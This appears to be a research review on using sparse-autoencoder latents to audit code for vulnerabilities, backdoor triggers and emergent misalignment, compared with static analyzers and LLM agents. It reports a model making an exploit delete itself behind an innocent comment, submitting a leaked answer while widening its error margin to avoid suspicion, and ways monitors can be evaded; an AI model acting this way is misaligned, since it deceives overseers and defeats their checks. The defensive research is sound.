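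Training on insecure code may still change latents for vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues chose latents for their effect on answers to general questions, where a latent for SQL injection would probably have little effect. In another test, they ranked latents by how much each changed on the training examples, averaged over insecure code and eight kinds of bad advice. The toxic persona latent came 58th. They don't describe most of the 57 latents above it, and a ranking for insecure code alone might be a better place to look for a vulnerability latent.

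The insecure-code model differed most from the other fine-tuned models in its behavior and in which of the ten latents were active. It was less misaligned overall than the models trained on bad advice, but more likely to talk about wanting control or violating privacy. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how they generated the data.

The toxic persona latent gave an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples (about 300 of 6,000) contained insecure code. The model gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions at that level, and mild misalignment appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. But scores on tests for vulnerable code also rose above the baseline before scores on the other behavioral tests did, so someone worried about the code may get an early warning by checking it directly.

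The toxic persona latent rose very little when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 human-written vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, so it doesn't simply track training on faulty code. The generated code may have raised it more because those examples show an assistant giving a user insecure code without a warning, which fits a malicious character, while most real vulnerabilities are honest mistakes. The difference could also come from the programming language, since PrimeVul is mostly C and C++ instead of Python, or from the amount of training, since Wang and colleagues stopped training on human-written data early if the model became incoherent.

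Further training reversed much of the change. After 35 small steps of training on secure code, the insecure-code model gave almost no malicious answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well for general questions, but it reduced insecure code less than training on secure code did. Both kinds of training also lowered the toxic persona latent's activation, though health advice didn't return it to its original level.

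*Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the experiment but trained the model on 10,000 benign examples after the insecure code. The resulting GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but gave some on two of eight questions when the system prompt was about coding. A latent's average activation over ordinary questions could also look normal. An auditor would therefore also need to run the comparison on prompts that resemble the training data, which is easy only if the auditor knows what that data was.

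### Latents that change without causing the behavior

Vetter and colleagues later cast doubt on the first step of diffing, which ranks latents by how much they changed. They repeated the analysis on four open models trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice, and found that a latent's place in the ranking didn't predict how well it steered the model. Only about 20% of the latents they picked by reading descriptions produced misaligned answers, but the picked latents did much better than random ones from the same list of most-changed latents.

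Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, propose another way to choose candidates. They take good and bad answers to the same prompt from one model and estimate how much each latent contributed to each answer:

```
attribution_i = −(g · d_i) × ((a − ā) · d_i)
```

Here a is the model's activation vector on a prompt token, ā is its average over many prompts, and d_i is the latent's direction. The gradient g measures how the loss on the answer changes with a. The first factor is positive if moving a along d_i would make the answer more likely, and the second is positive if a lies further along d_i than average. A latent scores high only if it could cause the answer and is active. Subtracting the score for the good answer leaves the latents that favored the bad one.

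In a model that had learned to give inaccurate health advice, Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that more of the top 100 latents ranked by attribution could steer misalignment than of the top 100 ranked by change in activation. They did not test vulnerable code, but attribution could be applied to it by comparing two login functions that the same model wrote for the same prompt, one that builds its SQL query by joining strings and one that uses placeholders. Attribution also requires prompts that sometimes produce the bad answer, and an auditor of a backdoored model may not have any.

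### Working back to the trigger

An auditor who can guess the bad behavior, such as writing a query with joined strings, may be able to work backwards to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reply with a fixed sentence whenever a prompt touched on a topic such as fruit. They then took harmless prompts, computed which changes to the activations would make that sentence more likely, and looked for latents whose directions matched those changes. A latent can score high on this match even when it is inactive, which is necessary because the harmless prompts don't contain the trigger.

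The method recovered the fruit trigger and another that required both fruit and snow sports. In a blind test, Hua trained a model with a trigger unknown to Qin, who worked out that it was astrology combined with prophetic language. Qin used a related method that learned a small set of latents to amplify, then tested prompts based on the results.

The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover peanuts from the warning about bananas. The steering vectors they found made the model give the warning, but the top latents were about subjects such as food safety, thunderstorms and gluten. In the unmodified Llama model, they tried to get from "Phobos and Deimos" back to Mars and found only one related latent, in one layer, among unrelated ones. They stopped work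 on the project but consider the toy results evidence that the problem can be solved.

None of their triggers led to vulnerable code. Triggers that do would probably be harder to find, because their search was for the cause of one fixed reply. Kumar's model learned four ways of writing an injectable query, with many different variable and table names, so any single line of code would represent only a small part of the behavior.

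## What automated code auditing would require

Model diffing helps someone who suspects a particular model, but most audits start with code whose author, human or model, may be unknown. Suppose a web application has thousands of functions, including the login function that joins strings. A useful detector would flag that function, leave the version with placeholders alone, and point to the line that builds the query. It would also give a reason that a reviewer can check, for example that the text a visitor types as a name becomes part of the database command. It would need to use little enough compute to run again whenever the code changes.

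These requirements conflict. Lowering a detector's cut-off catches more faults but raises more false alarms, and a detector that outputs an explanation with each result usually takes more compute to run than one that returns only a number.

### False alarms when faults are rare

The PrimeVul test set has about 44 safe functions for every vulnerable one. If a detector catches a share R of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags a share F of the safe ones, then

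```
precision = R / (R + 44F)
```

With R = 0.8 and F = 0.1, this is 0.8 / 5.2, or about 15%. The table applies the formula to four detectors that each catch 800 of the 1,000 vulnerable functions in a set of 45,000.

| Safe functions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 30,200 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4,400 | 15% |
| 1.8% | 800 | 50% |
| 0.2% | 88 | 90% |

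The top row shows the result for a detector with an AUROC of 0.6, assuming its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. The two Gemma 2 latents that predicted whether code would be correct had this AUROC, although that is a different task. Picking functions at random would give 2.2%, so such a detector would save almost no reading. Under the same assumption, matching the second row would require an AUROC of about 0.93.

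If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm, checking the second detector's alarms takes 867 hours, or 65 minutes for each vulnerability found. Checking the last detector's alarms takes 148 hours, or 11 minutes for each vulnerability found. In mature software, vulnerabilities may be much rarer than one function in 45. If one function in 1,000 were vulnerable, 0.8% of the second detector's alarms would be correct.

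SAGE used a whole dictionary and was trained on vulnerability labels. On PrimeVul, it found 32% of the vulnerable functions, and 19% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. No one has published results for a single latent on a test set with such a small share of vulnerable functions.

### Static analysis tools

Static analysis tools examine code without running it, mostly by matching known patterns or tracing data from a source, such as a web form, to a sensitive operation, such as a database query. They report the line and the rule it breaks. Their main weakness is that they miss some faults.

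*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) compares three static analysis tools with three language models on ten small C# projects containing 63 vulnerabilities. The language models received each project as a single prompt. The counts below are totals over the ten projects.

| Detector | Reports | Real vulnerabilities, of 63 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
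|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 15 | 13 | 87% | 21% | 0.33 |
| CodeQL | 26 | 21 | 81% | 33% | 0.47 |
| Snyk Code | 57 | 42 | 74% | 67% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 55 | 74% | 87% | 0.80 |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 48 | 79% | 76% | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70 | 52 | 74% | 83% | 0.78 |

The published averages make the static tools look worse than the totals across projects do. Gnieciak and Szandala averaged scores over projects and counted a tool's precision as zero on any project where it reported nothing. SonarQube's average precision is therefore 57%, although only two of its 15 reports were wrong. Snyk Code's average F1 is 0.546, but its F1 calculated from the totals is 0.70, not far behind the language models.

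The language models named the right file but always got the position within it wrong, which Gnieciak and Szandala attribute to the way models split text into tokens. The models also reported some libraries as obsolete when the projects already used the latest versions, which Gnieciak and Szandala count as hallucinations. GPT-4.1 took 4 to 18 seconds per project, while CodeQL took more than three minutes. The largest project has only 5,317 characters, though, and finding a flaw in two pages of code is much easier than in a large program. All three language models are also old by now.

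Default settings may understate what static tools can do. Khan, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *CauSec*, found 57 assumptions behind the design of tools that look for cryptographic mistakes. CogniCrypt, for example, hides alerts from certain third-party libraries because its designers expected many of them to be false. Khan and colleagues tested this kind of assumption on 57,038 manually checked alerts and found that whether it held depended on the tool and the library. They also cite an earlier study in which editing the Semgrep tool's configuration raised its detections from 26 to 76 out of 170.

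Static analysis tools have no rules for some faults. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) looked for twelve types of weakness in Python written by seven AI tools. CodeQL found no instances of six types, and it had no queries for three of those six. They used GPT-4o to check for the six types instead. One of the six was SQL injection, which CodeQL does have queries for. CodeQL may have found none because short snippets often don't show where their input comes from. Nothing in the login function itself shows a data-tracing tool that `name` came from an untrusted user.

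*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviews 246 static security analyzers described in research papers up to the end of 2024. Together the tools cover 161 CWE types, but each covers only 2.75 on average, and the vulnerabilities they detect are rarely exploitable. Only 43 of the papers report precision, 39 report recall and 9 report a false positive rate. Most show only that the tool finds some vulnerabilities, often on a small benchmark assembled by the tool's developers. Studies of bug latents have similar gaps, so they don't show that latents beat static analysis in general. Testing that would require running both on the same code.

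### Language models that find and test bugs

A stronger rival is a language-model agent, which reads a codebase, decides what to examine, and runs programs to test its suspicions. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, collected evidence on such agents from more than 50,000 sources, up to November 2026. These are some of the results on real software:

| Reports | Date | Share that held up |
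|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit, bugs that maintainers confirmed or fixed | May 2025 | 94% |
| XBOW, 886 closed reports on the bounty site HackerOne | June 2025 | 72% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 1,752 findings that outside firms assessed | May 2026 | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on a production codebase | October 2026 | 94.5% |

Most of these figures match the last row of the false-alarm table, where nine in ten alarms are right. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "true positive rate" for a form of precision when describing Mythos Preview, although the term normally means recall. The rate covers the findings that the firms reviewed, while the model's "candidates" include every crash or suspicion before any checking.

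Lbath and colleagues grade agents by precision rather than recall because people can check every report an agent delivers but don't know which vulnerabilities it misses in real software. An agent that reports only what it can prove might have excellent precision and still miss most flaws. Agents can at least find some flaws that people missed, as Mythos Preview did in code that experts and automated testing tools had examined for years.

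Agents get high precision partly by testing the flaws they suspect. Lbath and colleagues define a proof of vulnerability as an input or procedure that shows that a flaw is real. For the login function, an agent could start the application, type `alice' OR 'a'='a` as the name, and see whether it gets in. A maintainer can repeat that test without trusting the model. A successful test is much better evidence of a flaw than a latent's label, which at best gives the topic of the concern. Some weaknesses are harder to demonstrate, such as an outdated hash function that nobody can yet break without a lot of computation.

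The best agents' performance is weak evidence of how well a typical agent performs. In 2025, only about 5% of the reports sent to the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were valid. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested small open models as scanners of Python projects and found that they raised many false alarms and had very low accuracy. It judged them against the output of the static analysis tool Bandit, so a real flaw that Bandit missed would count as a false alarm, but this probably doesn't explain all the errors.

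The cost of an audit also varies. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that RepoAudit averages $2.54 and 0.44 hours per project. *OpenAnt* (2026), which also tests its findings by running code, cost $1,461.25 to run on eight projects, or about $183 each.

Fixing vulnerabilities has become a bigger obstacle than finding them. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), the company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by November 2, 2026, and knew of patches for 629. In a breakdown by Lbath and colleagues, maintainers fixed 25% of the reports that a security firm had reviewed first and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. The two groups may differ in severity and age, so the review may not explain the whole difference. Commercial scanners now try to reduce the work that each report creates. For example, Claude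 Security gives every finding a CWE category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix, according to SecurityWeek.

A latent that only adds more alarms would help very little. A useful latent would have to find flaws that agents miss, cost much less than agents do, or reveal something that an agent's report leaves out.

### When rewritten code silences a latent

An auditor also needs a detector to give the same answer when a programmer rewrites the code without changing what it does. These two versions build the same query, and the same attack works on both:

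```python
# version 1
query = ("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
         "' AND pw_hash = '" + digest(password) + "'")

# version 2
pieces = ["SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '", name,
          "' AND pw_hash = '", digest(password), "'"]
query = "".join(pieces)
```

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They studied TopK dictionaries, which score every latent on each input, keep the k highest and set the rest to zero. A latent can therefore drop out because others overtake it, even when its own score barely changes. Here is a made-up example with k = 4:

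| Latent | Score on version 1 | Score on version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Database query | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Password handling | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| User input | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| SQL injection | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| List of strings | 0.5 | 3.4 |

On version 1, the injection latent takes the last of the four places. On version 2, the latent for lists takes that place instead, so the injection latent has an activation of zero even though the evidence for it is almost as strong as before.

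In GPT-2, Huang and colleagues found that latents active on at least half of the inputs almost always stayed active when the input was paraphrased. Latents active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs did so 65% of the time in a small dictionary with k = 32 and 58.5% of the time in a larger one with k = 128. On held-out texts, the larger dictionary's rate was 46.7%. They varied k and the number of latents separately, and k explained nearly all of the decline from the smaller dictionary to the larger one. Latents that barely passed the activation cutoff on the original text became inactive 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

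The rarer latents survived about 65% to 67% of the time in Gemma 2 9B and 93% to 99% of the time in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Huang and colleagues also added a training term that rewards a dictionary for keeping the same latents above the cut on both sets of texts. This term raised survival on the second set from 46.7% to 55.5% in GPT-2 but did not improve it in Gemma.

If only 58.5% of a bug latent's detections survived refactoring, a detector that caught 80% of faulty functions would catch about 47% of them afterward, plus perhaps a few it had missed before. Someone hiding a backdoor could also use a public dictionary to rewrite the code until the latent stopped firing.

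Huang and colleagues paraphrased prose, not code, and averaged the activations of up to 64 tokens before applying the dictionary, so the results may differ for a latent that fires on one faulty line. A latent for a particular wording should stop firing when the wording changes. The JumpReLU dictionaries in Gemma Scope also work differently, because each latent fires when it exceeds its own threshold, regardless of the others. The injection latent in the table would fire on both versions with a threshold of 2.5, but only on the first with a threshold of 2.95.

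Latents for specific faults may be even less reliable than these. Huang and colleagues excluded latents active on less than 0.5% of inputs from their averages because they had too little data on them, and a latent for one kind of vulnerability would probably be that rare. The test is easy to run on code, since a program's own tests can confirm that a rewritten version still behaves the same.

### Monitoring a model as it writes code

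Latents are most likely to be useful for auditing when the monitored model is writing the code itself. Its activations already exist, so reading a latent takes very little extra computation. In Gemma 2 2B, scoring one JumpReLU latent takes 2,304 multiplications per token, while the model itself does about two billion. For code from another source, the auditor first has to run a model over all of it. A linear probe needs just as little computation as a latent, so this is an argument for reading activations in general.

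*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a classifier that estimates, as a model generates text, whether the model is reward hacking. Reward hacking means passing the test without doing the task, such as by writing a function that returns the expected answers for the test inputs and nothing else. The study fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, trained dictionaries on both copies, and then trained the classifier on the dictionary latents.

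*hacktrace* (2026) explains that the labels are a weak point because they record which copy of a model wrote a text, not whether the text contains cheating. A classifier could learn to recognize the copy, just as a bug classifier can learn the style of the people who wrote the faulty code. *hacktrace* takes all its examples from one coding model and labels each attempt by what it did, using hidden tests and a judge.

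To scan Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts, Anthropic first built pairs of contrasting examples to find latents for concepts it had chosen in advance, including deception, unsafe behavior and reward hacking. It then flagged a transcript if the highest activation of any of these latents was in the top 1% of a reference set. A version of Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

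The later steps are necessary because the latents alone would flag too many transcripts for people to read, as they would with code. A top-1% rule flags about one ordinary transcript in 100 for each latent, so 50 latents that fire independently would flag 39% of ordinary transcripts at least once. The real share would be lower because related latents overlap, but still too high.

In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview planned a "sneaky" way to edit files without permission and made its exploit delete itself after running. In a code comment, the model explained the deletion as a way to keep later file comparisons clean. Latents for strategic manipulation were active as it ran the cleanup commands, and a latent for concealed or deceptive actions fired on the line that triggered the exploit. A reviewer who saw only the code and the comment could easily have accepted the innocent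 explanation.

In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which held the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, but latents for cheating became active once it had the answer. It submitted the leaked number and widened the margin of error to look less suspicious. The latents fit Anthropic's interpretation that the search was accidental and the concealment deliberate, which the search command alone could not show. The model also stated its plan in its written reasoning, so a person reading it would have caught the concealment without the latents.

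A third case would be a false alarm for a code auditor. The model had to delete some files, but a mistake in the training setup had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A latent for guilt and shame over wrongdoing fired, although the solution was valid. Anthropic was still concerned by the episode because training on it might teach the model to ignore restrictions. A latent like this may reflect how the model treats an action without indicating whether the code works.

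Anthropic did not use the latents' activations directly as a training signal. Doing so could teach a model to misbehave without activating them, and *hacktrace* describes the same problem for monitors that detect cheating. Outsiders could run this kind of check only on an open-weight model for which someone had trained a dictionary.

### Sorting code before a costlier review

Auditors could also use latents to choose which functions get an expensive review. For the same 45,000 functions, suppose that a careful reviewer, human or AI, catches 90% of the vulnerabilities it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the safe functions. The table shows the results if a latent first selects the functions to review, assuming that the latent and the reviewer make independent mistakes.

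| First step | Functions to review | Vulnerabilities found, of 1,000 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45,000 | 900 | 440 |
| Latent: 80% recall, flags 10% of safe functions | 5,200 | 720 | 44 |
| Same latent, cut-off lowered to 95% recall | 14,900 | 855 | 139 |
| Latent with an AUROC of 0.6, 80% recall | 31,000 | 720 | 302 |

The setup in the second row cuts reviewing by 88%, but the reviewer finds 180 fewer vulnerabilities because they never see code the latent fails to flag. Lowering the cut-off recovers most of those vulnerabilities and still cuts reviewing by two thirds. The weak latent in the last row misses as many vulnerabilities as the one in the second row but cuts reviewing by less than a third.

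Other cheap filters already do this job. *OpenAnt* uses static analysis to drop functions that fail a reachability check before a language model examines the rest. Analyzing every function would have cost about $23,700, and the paper reports a saving of more than 96%. Its total spending of $1,461 implies about 94%, perhaps because that total includes other steps.

A latent would be worth adding to such a filter if it caught vulnerable functions that the filter misses, or ruled out safe ones that the filter keeps. A researcher could test this by running both on code with known vulnerabilities and counting how many each misses for the same amount of reviewing work. No published study appears to have done this.
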